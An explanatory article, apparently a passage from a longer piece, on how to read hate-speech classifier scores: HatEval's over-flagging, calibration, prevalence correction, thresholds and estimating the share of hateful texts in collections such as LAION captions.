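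These words also limit how widely the 82% applies. The test tweets were collected by keyword search, so even the harmless ones often contain these words. Few tweets in a random sample would, so a classifier should raise far fewer false alarms there. A researcher who collects tweets about immigration by keyword, however, recreates the test conditions.

The over-flagging is hard to see in some published scores. Stappen and colleagues report an F1 of about 0.60 for both a network of this kind and a support vector machine, and note that the support vector machine beats the competition average of 0.448. But the network's precision of 43% and recall of 94% give an F1 of 0.59 for the hate class alone, and its macro-F1 is only about 0.37. They were probably comparing their F1 for hate with other people's macro-F1. A program that flags every tweet in this test also gets 0.59 for hate, so anyone who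 sees a HatEval score near 0.6 should check which kind of F1 it is.

### Other training data gives better results

*TweetEval* attributes the drop in score between validation and test to the different collection periods, and a change in dates can lower accuracy. *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models* (2024) compared several tweet-classification tasks and found that hate detection lost the most accuracy on tweets from a later period. It also found that the share of hateful tweets had changed between the periods, which can lower accuracy by itself. In HatEval, though, that share is about 42% in both the validation and test sets.

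Tweets written much later than HatEval's were better training material. Bianchi, Hills and colleagues (2022), in *It's Not Just Hate*, collected just over 40,000 American and British tweets about immigration from 2020 and 2021, two to three years after HatEval's. Ten trained students labelled them for six kinds of incivility and intolerance and discussed every disagreement until they settled it. RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned on these tweets, scored 0.63 on HatEval's test, and a larger version scored 0.65. Neither had trained on HatEval, and half of that test is about women, whom the new dataset wasn't designed to cover. If a gap of a few months had caused the Cardiff model's low score, a gap of years should have lowered these scores even more.

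Caselli and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, fine-tuning BERT on different data and scoring each version on HatEval's test. BERT scored 0.480 when fine-tuned on HatEval's own data. When fine-tuned on tweets from the offensive-language competition of the same year, it scored 0.545 with the original labels for offensive language and 0.611 with a stricter set of labels for abuse. The abuse labels led to a higher score than HatEval's own labels even though they cover abuse of anyone for any reason.

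Some of that advantage comes from flagging fewer tweets. Trained on the abuse labels, BERT had a precision of 0.545 and a recall of 0.571, so it flagged about 44% of the test tweets. The sister model flagged 88%. A higher threshold might therefore fix part of the problem in a HatEval-trained model, though we can't tell from these scores how much. But a program that flagged 44% of the tweets at random would get only 0.50, so BERT learned something useful from the abuse labels.

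Pretraining on more unlabelled tweets makes little difference to the HatEval score. *TimeLMs* (Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues, 2022) compared later Twitter models after fine-tuning each on HatEval. BERTweet, pretrained on 900 million tweets, scored 0.564. Cardiff's successor models scored 0.581 with 90 million tweets up to 2019 and 0.551 with 124 million up to 2021, so the best of them gained less than three points over the original model's best run. *Is It Worth the (Environmental) Cost?* (2022) averaged five runs per model and found that models updated with tweets from 2020 to 2022 scored about one to five points lower on the hate task than the 2019 version. HatEval's tweets are from 2018, so newer tweets were little help.

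A much larger model has the same problem. In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) fine-tuned a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion weights, about 30 times as many as RoBERTa-base. The table compares their results with those of other models on HatEval's English test.

| Model | What it learnt hate or abuse from | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiff model (*TweetEval*) | HatEval | 0.523 |
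| Qwen3, 4 billion weights (Edman and colleagues) | HatEval | 0.557 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights (Edman and colleagues) | 36 datasets, including HatEval | 0.568 |
| BERT (Caselli and colleagues) | Tweets labelled for abuse of any kind | 0.611 |
| RoBERTa-base (Bianchi and colleagues) | Tweets about immigration, 2020–2021 | 0.63 |
| GPT5-mini (Edman and colleagues) | No fine-tuning, only an instruction | 0.668 |

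GPT5-mini, a small general-purpose model from OpenAI, beat the fine-tuned Qwen3 by 11 points on HatEval's hate task. In 14 of the 17 tests Edman and colleagues ran, Qwen3 did better than GPT5-mini after training on examples from the same dataset. This is expected, since those examples show how the dataset's annotators used the labels. HatEval's hate task is one of the three exceptions and has the widest gap. However, HatEval's test labels have been public for years, so GPT5-mini may have been trained on them.

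Some outside models score lower. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022) describes models that Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, trained to find toxic comments. Without any training on HatEval, they scored between 0.518 and 0.577 on its test, and the Perspective service of the time scored 0.520. These general toxicity detectors did about as well as the Cardiff model, which was trained on 9,000 examples of the task.

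The most likely explanation is that models learn a rule about words from HatEval's English training set that fails on its test set. The outside models were trained on labels from people who used other definitions, in other years and sometimes on other platforms, yet several of them match the test labels better than the HatEval-trained models do. This suggests that the training tweets are the unusual ones. Running one of the outside models on the training tweets would test this. If it agreed with their labels much less often than with the test labels, the problem would be in the training set.

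The scores also top out at about 0.7. The best published result that Edman and colleagues list is 0.708, from the language model Flan-UL2, and the crowd workers in *RAFT* reached only 0.722 against the official labels, even with the guidelines in front of them. Both results are well above 0.523, but fine-tuning a newer model on the same 9,000 tweets is unlikely to close much of the gap.

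## Reading the score of a single text as a percentage

A user who gives the Cardiff model one post and gets a hate score of 0.83 will probably read it as "83% hateful". The formula behind the score makes it look like a percentage whatever the model has learnt. Whether it can be read as one depends on the training labels and the kind of text the user enters.

### From two logits to one score

The usual name for the model's two raw outputs, *h* for "hate" and *n* for "not-hate", is logits. They have no unit and can be negative. The softmax function turns them into scores by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each and dividing by the sum:

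hate score = e^*h* / (e^*h* + e^*n*)

Dividing the top and bottom by e^*h* gives the shorter formula used earlier, 1 / (1 + e^(*n* − *h*)), which depends only on the gap between the logits.

The calculation also works backwards. The two scores that Cardiff NLP reports for "Good night" give the gap:

*h* − *n* = ln(0.0832 / 0.9168) = −2.40

The fraction inside the logarithm is the odds of hate, here about 1 to 11. A gap of zero means even odds and a score of 0.5, and each unit added to the gap multiplies the odds by 2.718. Near 0 and 1, large differences in the odds change the score very little. Adding 1.59 to the gap raises a score of 0.50 to 0.83, but a score of 0.990 only to 0.998.

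### Four meanings of "83% hateful"

People use the phrase for at least four different things:

- **Probability:** of the texts that get this score, 83% have the label "hate".
- **Severity:** the text is 83% of the way from harmless to the worst hate imaginable.
- **Amount:** 83% of the text is hateful.
- **Agreement:** 83 of 100 readers would call the text hateful.

Fine-tuning supports only the probability, because of how the penalty works. Suppose the training data contain 100 tweets that the model can't tell apart, and 83 of them have the label "hate". The model has to give them all the same score *s*, and its average penalty is

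−0.83 ln(*s*) − 0.17 ln(1 − *s*)

Suppose annotators marked 83 of 100 similar training tweets as hate. If the model gives all 100 the same score, the average penalty is 0.69 at a score of 0.5 and 0.79 at 0.99. It is lowest, at 0.46, when the score is 0.83. Training therefore pulls the score towards the share of similar tweets that annotators marked as hate. This fails if the model memorises the tweets, because it can then lower the penalty further by scoring the 83 near 1 and the other 17 near 0. It may also give new tweets scores that are just as extreme but less justified.

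This penalty doesn't measure severity. HatEval gives mild and extreme hate the same label, so scoring a threat above a stereotype doesn't reduce the penalty. In practice, scores often rise with severity, probably because extreme hate is easier to recognise. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) tested an unnamed commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. On 7,599 comments with separate severity ratings, the model's probabilities had a rank correlation of 0.79 with those ratings. That is high enough to roughly order many comments by severity, but a post scored 0.9 isn't necessarily worse than one scored 0.8.

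The two ideas are easy to confuse. Das, Saha and Das (2022), in *Which one is more toxic?*, describe the Cardiff hate model as "an end-to-end regression model" because it outputs a number between 0 and 1. A regression model learns to predict a quantity, whereas the Cardiff model learnt from yes-or-no labels. For a competition to predict which of two comments expert raters would find more harmful, they had to train the model further on graded data. One source was Reddit comments that people had ranked in groups of four. For another, they made up a scale that gave 12 points for "severe toxic", 8 for a threat and 5 for obscenity. The retrained model agreed with the raters on about 80% of pairs, one percentage point more than ordinary BERT trained in the same way. Because these results come from the retrained model, they provide little evidence about how well the original hate score measures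 severity.

Each HatEval tweet has one label for the whole text, so a model trained on these labels doesn't learn to measure how much of the text is hateful. A long post with a single hateful sentence can correctly score 0.99.

Agreement among readers is closer to probability, but HatEval's labels discard it. A label decided by two votes to one counts the same as a unanimous one. If 83% of readers would call a text hateful and three random readers vote on its label, at least two will vote "hate" 92% of the time, so a perfect predictor of the majority label would give the text 0.92. For a text that 30% of readers would call hateful, it would give 0.22.

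Google's Perspective defines its score as agreement among readers. A question on GitHub quotes its documentation, in which "You are an idiot" might score 0.8 for toxicity, "indicating that 8 out of 10 people would perceive that comment as toxic". But Perspective's wording has varied. One version of its home page, Perspective API's *Using machine learning to reduce toxicity online*, describes the score as the likelihood that "someone" will perceive the text as toxic. Read literally, that is a different number. If each reader has a 20% chance of objecting, the chance that at least one of ten objects is 89%. Another version of the page refers to the "perceived impact" of a text, which sounds more like severity. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"* reports a score of 0.32 as a "32% probability of being 'toxic'", which leaves out the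 readers.

Perspective's definition at least fits its training data, which, according to Yadav, included Civil Comments, a large collection of online comments in which each comment's toxicity value is the share of raters who called it toxic. Yadav also tested whether models were least certain about the comments that divided the raters. Perspective scored 0.75 and the unnamed commercial model 0.56, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A toxicity score near 0.5 from a model that was not trained on divided votes is therefore weak evidence that people would disagree about the text. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day.

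Even if a score is the true share of readers who find a text toxic, that share depends on which readers are asked and what they are asked. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants disagreed in some way on 85% of comments. They also rated toxicity on a scale, and most of the toxic ratings were "slightly" or "moderately". If every reader finds a comment slightly toxic, the share is 100% even though the severity is low.

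### Checking the scores against labels

A classifier is calibrated when its scores match frequencies, so that about 80% of the texts it scores at 0.8 are hateful. To test this, the tester sorts labelled texts that the model hasn't trained on into bins by score, then compares the average score in each bin with the share of texts that are hateful. A reliability diagram plots that share against the average score. For a calibrated model the points lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean that the scores are too high.

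The expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average distance between score and share, weighted by the number of texts in each bin. An invented example with 1,000 texts and only three bins:

| Hate score | Texts | Average score | Share hateful | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 600 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
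| 0.8 to 1 | 200 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.35, or about 0.12. The many easy texts with low scores keep the average down, but the high scores, where a moderator would act, are off by 0.35.

*Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) states that classifiers with softmax outputs are known to be well calibrated, and most of the calibration curves for its own RoBERTa classifiers lie close to the diagonal. But softmax only ensures that the scores add up to 1, and *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work which found that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident. Calibration also depends heavily on how much the test texts differ from the training texts. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (2020), RoBERTa was trained to spot paraphrases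 among questions and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.031 on that task. On pairs of tweets, its ECE roughly tripled to 0.096, while its accuracy fell only from 90% to 86%.

Recent tests of hate and toxicity classifiers also found small calibration errors in some conditions and large ones in others. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 160,000 Civil Comments and measured an ECE of 0.013 on other comments from the same collection. Classifiers in use rarely score text that matches their training data so closely. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) tested several models that had no training examples for the task. Their ECE was at most 0.020 on one task but between 0.214 and 0.340 on HateXplain, a dataset of hateful, offensive and normal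 posts.

Yadav compared ready-made classifiers on 435 comments, half of them toxic by majority vote:

| Classifier | ECE |
|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.088 |
| Detoxify, version trained on Civil Comments | 0.129 |
| HateBERT, fine-tuned on Civil Comments | 0.152 |
| Detoxify, version trained on Wikipedia comments | 0.240 |
| Five open models built to screen chatbot text | 0.123 to 0.433 |

Yadav measured these errors against the share of raters who called a comment toxic, which is harder to predict for a model trained on majority labels. The unnamed commercial model was worse on a larger random sample, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.33. On average, only 49% of raters had called a comment toxic when it scored at 0.97.

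Cardiff NLP's description page gives no calibration test for the hate model, but its sister model's error counts can be worked out from the published accuracy and macro-F1. The sister model scored 2,622 of the 2,970 HatEval test tweets above 0.5, and 1,214 of those (46%) were hateful. If its scores were calibrated, that percentage would match the average score of those 2,622 tweets, which must be above 50%. Its scores for these tweets are therefore too high on average, even though hate is as common in the test set as in the training set.

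A classifier can have a low ECE and still be useless. One that gave every HatEval tweet a score of 0.42 would be almost perfectly calibrated, but its scores couldn't separate hateful tweets from the rest. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a comparison of language models used as moderators, the model with the lowest ECE of the models ranked also missed harmful texts most often. Another model had an ECE of 0.030 on harmful texts and 0.730 on the harmless ones it wrongly flagged.

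### Repairing the scores

The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides both logits by the same number *T* before applying softmax. A *T* above 1 moves every score towards 0.5. For example, with *T* = 3, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.82. The user chooses the *T* that gives the lowest penalty on a set of labelled texts, ideally from the collection the classifier will score.

Temperature scaling can cut the ECE without making the model better at telling texts apart. *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing* (2026) reports a RoBERTa classifier whose ECE on Twitter posts fell from 0.509 to 0.018 with a *T* of 9.52, while its ranking of the posts hardly changed. In a classifier with two labels, a *T* that large would turn a score of 0.99 into 0.62.

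With two labels, temperature scaling also never moves a score across 0.5, so it can't correct the sister model, whose flagged tweets should average 0.46. Correcting it requires a method that can shift scores as well as compress them. Platt scaling multiplies the logit gap by one fitted number and adds another. Isotonic regression replaces each score with the share of hateful texts among labelled examples with similar scores, while ensuring that a higher score never gets a lower result. Perez-Lebel and colleagues tried five such methods on six hate-speech models and 14 datasets. Isotonic regression improved decisions the most and was at least ten times faster than the others. It can still leave some calibration error, as with Yadav's commercial model, where it reduced the ECE on random comments from 0.33 to 0.13.

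Even a calibrated score can mislead someone judging a single text, because calibration describes only averages. Imagine 200 tweets that all score 0.80. A hundred contain a violent threat, and 98 of those are hateful. The other hundred contain a partisan hashtag, and 62 of those are hateful. The score is perfectly calibrated, since 160 of the 200 are hateful, but a reader who sees the hashtag should put the probability at 62%.

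Surana's classifier, for example, had an overall ECE of 0.013, but its ECE was between 0.039 and 0.144 on comments that mention particular identity groups. Small groups inflate the figure (the highest comes from 83 comments spread over up to 15 bins), but the classifier also made more errors on each of these groups than on other comments. Temperature scaling couldn't help because it applies one *T* to all comments, and the best overall value was 1, which leaves the scores unchanged.

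### When hate is rarer than in the training data

About 42% of HatEval's training tweets are hateful, so there are 1.4 non-hateful tweets for every hateful one. If only 0.7% of the posts a user wants to check are hateful, a little below the 1% estimate for online speech that Zheng and colleagues cite, there are 142 non-hateful posts for every hateful one. A larger share of the high-scoring posts will then be non-hateful, so the user should read the same score as a lower probability that a post is hateful.

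Bayes' rule shows by how much. The odds that a text is hateful, given its content, are the product of two quantities:

odds of hate = (how often hateful texts look like this / how often other texts look like this) × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds before anyone reads the text. They are 0.42 / 0.58, or 0.724, in training and 0.007 / 0.993, or 0.00705, in use. If the first quantity stays the same, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the prior odds:

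new odds = *s* / (1 − *s*) × 0.00705 / 0.724

The ratio is about 1/103. A score of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1, and multiplying by the ratio gives odds of 0.088 to 1. Dividing the new odds by one plus the new odds gives a probability of 0.081.

| Hate score | Odds in training | Odds in use | Probability in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.0097 | 1% |
| 0.83 | 4.9 | 0.048 | 5% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.088 | 8% |
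| 0.99 | 99 | 0.96 | 49% |
| 0.999 | 999 | 9.7 | 91% |

The correction subtracts 4.63 from the gap between the logits. The post from the start of this section, which scored 0.83, would then have about a 5% chance of being hateful, and even a post that scored 0.99 would have only about a 50% chance.

The correction makes two assumptions, and the Cardiff model probably violates both. The first is that the scores are calibrated for the training mix. The sister model's scores are too high even before prevalence changes, so its corrected probabilities would be too high too.

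The other assumption is that hateful texts look the same in both places, and so do harmless ones. Harmless posts in a random sample should resemble hate less often than those from HatEval's keyword searches, so fewer of the posts scored 0.90 would be false alarms than the table implies. Many hateful posts in a random sample also attack groups that HatEval didn't cover, and these may score low. Corrected scores can also be too high. The correction would change nothing on HatEval's test set, which has the same 42% prevalence as its training set, but the wall hashtags are a much weaker sign of hate there than in training, so posts containing them could still score too high.

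Some methods estimate the new prevalence from the scores alone, without any labelling. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tried one on Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities, in a study of detecting misbehaviour by AI systems. The correction made F1 worse, even though the error had looked like a simple problem of prevalence, with Jev's average score typically missing the true share of positive cases within each test set by 0.125.

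The table is still a useful warning that a score of 0.90 may mean little. A better way to find out what that score means in a given collection is to draw 100 posts that scored close to 0.90 and have people label them. If 8 are hateful, the true share among such posts is probably between 4% and 15%. This range is wide, but it doesn't rely on either assumption.

### Choosing a threshold

The usual threshold of 0.5 comes from giving each text the label with the higher score. Perspective has no "not hate" label to compare, so using 0.5 there is a choice. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), which tests hate-speech detectors on a set of sentences, turned Perspective's scores into labels with a cutoff of 50%. Using the same cutoff for every classifier makes them easier to compare, but that cutoff isn't necessarily right for deciding what to do with a post.

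A better threshold follows from the costs of the two errors. Let *p* be the probability that a text is hateful, *a* the cost of flagging a harmless text and *m* the cost of missing a hateful one. Flagging costs (1 − *p*) × *a* on average, and not flagging costs *p* × *m*. Flagging is cheaper when

*p* > *a* / (*a* + *m*)

The best threshold for deleting a post is 0.5 only if wrongly deleting a post is as bad as leaving a hateful one up. If leaving a hateful post up is five times as bad, the threshold is 1/6, or about 0.17. If wrongly deleting a post is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.9.

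The formula needs a real probability, so a user with raw scores has to convert the threshold. At a prevalence of 0.7%, and if the assumptions behind the correction held, the thresholds would be:

| Costs | Threshold for the probability | Threshold for the hate score |
|---|---|---|
| A miss is five times as bad | 0.17 | 0.954 |
| Both errors are equally bad | 0.50 | 0.990 |
| A false alarm is nine times as bad | 0.90 | 0.9989 |

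Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that moving the threshold in this way leads to the same decisions as recalibrating the scores, as long as a higher score never means a lower probability. They also find that ECE is a poor guide to how much recalibration would improve decisions. For example, if 70% of the texts scored 0.95 are hateful, their scores are 0.25 too high, but recalibrating them to 0.70 would not change the decision at a threshold of 0.5.

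Many moderators can also ask a person to review a post. Yadav assigns a penalty of 5 to a miss, 1 to a false alarm and 0.5 to a human review. If *p* is the probability that a post is hateful, the expected penalty is 5*p* for leaving it up and 1 − *p* for removing it. The expected penalty is lowest when moderators leave up posts with a probability below 0.1, remove those above 0.5 and send the rest to a reviewer. Reviewers get posts that are more likely harmless than hateful because a miss has the largest penalty.

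Researchers often choose the threshold that gives the best F1 on labelled data instead. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026), raising the threshold for detecting attempts to get around a chatbot's safety rules to 0.85 improved F1 from 0.717 to 0.833, but a new threshold for toxicity in the same dataset made almost no difference. Choosing a threshold this way doesn't account for how serious the user considers each kind of error. *Just Ask Jev* cites a proof that, for calibrated scores, the threshold with the best F1 equals half the best F1 those scores can reach. A classifier that could reach an F1 of 0.60 would therefore have a threshold of 0.30, whether the user wanted to delete posts or only count them.

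A threshold that works for one kind of text may fail for another. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2025) compared Perspective's scores for German tweets with its scores for the same tweets translated into English. On average, moderation based on the scores would affect four times as many tweets in German as in English.

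## Counting the hateful texts in a collection

Many people use a hate classifier to estimate how much hate there is in a month of posts or in a dataset. They score every text and report the share above the threshold. That share includes false positives and leaves out the hate that the classifier missed. When hate is rare, false positives can outnumber hateful texts many times over.

In a hypothetical collection of 10,000 texts, 70 are hateful, a prevalence of 0.7%. The classifier has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%, which means it flags 10% of the harmless texts.

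| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Harmless | 993 | 8,937 | 9,930 |
| Total | 1,049 | 8,951 | 10,000 |

The classifier flags 10.5% of the texts, 15 times the true share of hateful texts. Only 56 of the 1,049 flagged texts are hateful, so precision is about 5%. On a test set where 42% of the texts are hateful, as in HatEval, the same error rates would give a precision of 85%.

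With recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and prevalence *p*, the general formula is

flagged share = *r* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

When *p* is small, the second term dominates. In the example, perfect recall would raise the flagged share only from 10.5% to 10.6%. Lowering the false-positive rate to 1% would reduce it to 1.6%, still more than twice the true share. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, by Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), describes how Pinterest estimates what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. They calculate that at a prevalence of 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false.

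At some higher threshold the false positives and the misses will cancel out, but the user can't find it from the scores alone.

### Correcting the flagged share

If the two error rates are known, the formula can be solved for *p*. The result is the Rogan-Gladen correction, named after the two researchers who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests:

*p* = (flagged share − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

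In the example this gives (0.1049 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.0049 / 0.70, or 0.7%, which is exactly right. It's right because the example uses the exact error rates. A real user has to estimate them, and a small mistake in the false-positive rate swamps the result:

| False-positive rate the user assumes | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|
| 9% | 2.1% |
| 9.5% | 1.4% |
| 10% (correct) | 0.7% |
| 10.5% | −0.01% |
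| 11% | −0.7% |

Changing the assumed false-positive rate by half a percentage point either doubles the estimate or reduces it to zero. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that the corrected figure becomes negative whenever the flagged share is lower than the assumed false-positive rate. An error in recall has much less effect here, since assuming 70% instead of 80% gives an estimate of 0.8%.

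Few users know a false-positive rate to within half a percentage point. Suppose a classifier flags 100 of 1,000 texts that someone has labelled harmless by hand. The estimated false-positive rate is 10%, give or take 1.9 points. After the division by 0.70, the prevalence is uncertain by 2.7 points in either direction. Estimating the false-positive rate to within 0.1 points would take about 346,000 harmless texts.

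Correcting the count with error rates from a published test is worse. The Cardiff model's sister model found about 97% of the hate in HatEval's test set but also flagged about 82% of the harmless tweets. If it flagged 10% of some other collection, correcting for those rates would give a prevalence of minus 480%. That is impossible, so the rates don't apply to the new texts. If the mismatch were smaller, the estimate could be wrong but still look plausible.

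The correction is more useful for common categories. *AraCrypto-ML* (2026) applied it to machine-assigned labels on Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency, and the share of promotional posts fell from 23.9% to 15.0%. The result also depended on whose labels were treated as correct. For educational posts, the corrected share was 19.5% with the final agreed labels, 12.7% with the first annotator's and 24.0% with the second's. People also disagree about what counts as hate, so a corrected figure for hate needs a warning that it depends on whose labels were used.

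The count also needs a margin of error that includes the uncertainty in the error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to judge whether pairs of items from peer reviews were similar, and measured its errors on 164 labelled pairs. The researchers redrew both the data and the two error rates at random 10,000 times, repeated the correction each time, and took the interval from the spread of the results. This accounts for chance in the 164 pairs, but still assumes that the model errs equally often across all 65,704 pairs in the study.

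Pinterest's rule of thumb is to apply the correction once the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured share. Dobi and colleagues estimate the error rates on a random part of the sample they are measuring, which avoids the problem of using error rates from other data.

### Labelling a random sample

When hate is rare, it is usually better to have people label a random sample and report the share they find hateful, which leaves no classifier error to correct. With 1,000 labels, this estimate would be uncertain by about half a point, compared with 2.7 points for the corrected estimate that used the same number of labels.

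The table shows 95% confidence intervals for samples from a large collection in which about 0.7% of the texts turn out to be hateful. If the sampling were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the intervals would contain the true share. The table uses the Wilson method, which works better with small counts than the textbook formula.

| Texts labelled | Hateful texts found | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
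| 300 | 2 | 0.18% to 2.40% |
| 1,000 | 7 | 0.34% to 1.44% |
| 5,000 | 35 | 0.50% to 0.97% |
| 10,000 | 70 | 0.55% to 0.88% |

A thousand labels are enough to reject the classifier's 10.5%, but too few to distinguish a true figure of 0.5% from one of 1%. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) calculates the sample sizes needed for greater precision. Estimating a prevalence of 1% to within a fifth of its value (0.8% to 1.2%) takes 9,508 labels, and to within a tenth takes 38,031. At a prevalence of 0.1%, estimating to within a tenth takes 383,762. The precision depends mainly on how many hateful texts the sample contains. About 100 are needed to get within a fifth, and about 400 to get within a tenth.

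Wei and colleagues' annotator labelled about 600 Reddit comments an hour for personal attacks. At that speed, 1,000 texts would take under two hours and 9,508 would take about 16, though hate that depends on coded language would probably take longer to label.

Human labellers make false positives too, and the same formula applies to them. If they found all the hate in the example but also marked 1% of harmless texts as hateful, they would report 1.7% instead of the true 0.7%. A second reader should therefore check each of the few texts that the first marked as hateful.

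A classifier can still reduce the work by helping to choose which texts people label. In the example, the user could label 500 of the 1,049 flagged texts and 500 of the 8,951 others, then weight each group's result by the group's size. A typical result would be 27 hateful texts in the first group and one in the second:

0.1049 × 27/500 + 0.8951 × 1/500 = 0.0075

The estimate is 0.75%, and its margin of error is about 0.4 points instead of 0.5. A purely random sample would need about 1,900 labels to do as well. But each hateful text found in the second group adds 0.18 points to the estimate, so one wrong label there shifts it by a quarter of the true prevalence.

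Wei and colleagues tested a finer version on Civil Comments, in which 4.1% of the comments were toxic. To estimate that share to within a fifth of its value, they needed to label 2,247 comments chosen at random, but only about 940 when they first sorted the comments into eight groups by RoBERTa classifier score. A poor classifier makes this method less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate, because people still label the comments and each group is weighted by its known size.

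Pinterest gives items with higher risk scores and more views a higher chance of selection, then weights the results to correct for this, so an item with three times the chance counts for a third as much. Dobi and colleagues report that they found 6 to 11 times as many violations for the same number of labels by using the risk scores. But when they favoured high scores much more strongly in a simulation, the confidence interval became 2.9 times as wide, because very uneven weights let a few items dominate the estimate.

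A large language model now produces most of Pinterest's labels, and people check it regularly. Using the model makes daily measurement affordable, but it brings back the false-positive problem.

### When a comparison holds despite the errors

Users who accept that the level is wrong often hope that a comparison is safe, because the same classifier scored both sides. That is true up to a point. If recall and the false-positive rate are the same on both sides, then

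difference in flagged shares = (*r* − *f*) × difference in prevalence

*Beyond survivorship bias* (2026) derives this for a classifier used in drug discovery. The constant part of the false positives cancels, and the remaining difference has the right sign but is too small. If the error rates differ, nothing guarantees even the sign. In these three invented comparisons, recall is always 80%:

| | Prevalence in A and B | False-positive rate in A and B | Flagged share in A and B |
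|---|---|---|---|
| B has twice as much hate, equal errors | 0.7%, 1.4% | 10%, 10% | 10.5%, 11.0% |
| Equal hate, unequal errors | 0.7%, 0.7% | 10%, 12% | 10.5%, 12.5% |
| A has twice as much hate, unequal errors | 1.4%, 0.7% | 10%, 12% | 11.0%, 12.5% |

In the first row, the user would correctly conclude that B has more hate, but a doubling would look like an increase of about 5%. Equal error rates therefore preserve the direction of a difference but not the ratio. The user could still miss the difference, because with random samples of 10,000 texts from each collection, chance alone can easily shift the gap by 0.9 points, which is more than the 0.5-point gap itself.

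In the second row, two extra false alarms per hundred harmless texts produce a difference four times as large as a real doubling of hate does. In the third row, the extra false alarms reverse the ranking.

TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, compared Perspective's labels with human labels on 448,000 Civil Comments. Perspective was 92% accurate, but it mislabelled comments as toxic more often when they disclosed a racial or ethnic identity. They then examined how toxicity was related to the number of likes a comment received, taking identity disclosure into account. Likes had a small negative effect with Perspective's labels but no detectable effect with the human labels. A researcher with only Perspective's labels would have reported a finding about online behaviour that came from the classifier's errors.

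TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed 48 studies that used trained text classifiers. Of these, 85% reported figures such as precision or recall, but only one corrected its results for classification error. They explain that in a simple regression with one explanatory variable, random errors can only make a real effect look smaller. Some researchers assume this is true of all errors, but in more complicated models even random errors can exaggerate an effect, and errors related to another variable can bias the result in any direction.

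Error rates can also change over time even when the classifier stays the same. If a border dispute leads many people to post about immigration for a week, a HatEval-trained model may flag more of their harmless posts because they contain words it associates with hate. The flagged share would then rise even if nobody had become more hateful. For this kind of reason, Dobi and colleagues treat every sudden rise in their figures as suspect. Before accepting one, they relabel the same items and have experts check those that affect the result most.

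A user can test a comparison by hand-labelling random samples of flagged and unflagged texts from each side and estimating each side's prevalence separately. For regressions, TeBlunthuis and colleagues use a hand-labelled sample to model how the errors depend on the other variables. Their method worked in simulations even with biased classifiers, and they provide it as a package for the statistics program R. Reporting the classifier's F1 can't replace these checks, because a single average can hide unequal errors.

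### The Hate Content Rate and the LAION captions

The best-known count made with a HatEval-trained detector concerns data from LAION, a German non-profit, that developers have used to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. LAION publishes lists of web images with their alt text, the short description that a web page attaches to an image. LAION-400M has about 400 million of these image-text pairs, and LAION-2B-en, the English part of the later LAION-5B, has 2.32 billion.

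Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) asked in *Into the LAION's Den* whether the larger dataset also contained a larger share of hate. They sampled 100,000 random captions from each of the smaller dataset's 32 files and each of the larger one's 128, for totals of 3.2 million and 12.8 million. They scored the captions with pysentimiento (Pérez, Giudici and Luque, 2021), a free toolkit built for social researchers. Its hate model, trained on HatEval, scores each text separately for hateful, targeted and aggressive content.

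The Hate Content Rate is the percentage of captions that score above a chosen threshold. Birhane and colleagues calculated it for each of the three scores and for a combined version, which counts a caption if any of its scores is high enough. At a threshold of 0.5, the combined results were:

| | Captions scored | Hate Content Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 3.2 million | 0.298% | 0.292% to 0.304% |
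| LAION-2B-en | 12.8 million | 0.344% | 0.341% to 0.347% |

The larger dataset had 46 more flagged captions per 100,000, a relative increase of 15%. The paper's headline figure of "nearly 12%" is deliberately cautious because it compares the bottom of the higher interval with the top of the lower one. The larger dataset also had the higher rate at every other threshold, for all three scores. The samples are so large that chance is not a credible explanation for the difference.

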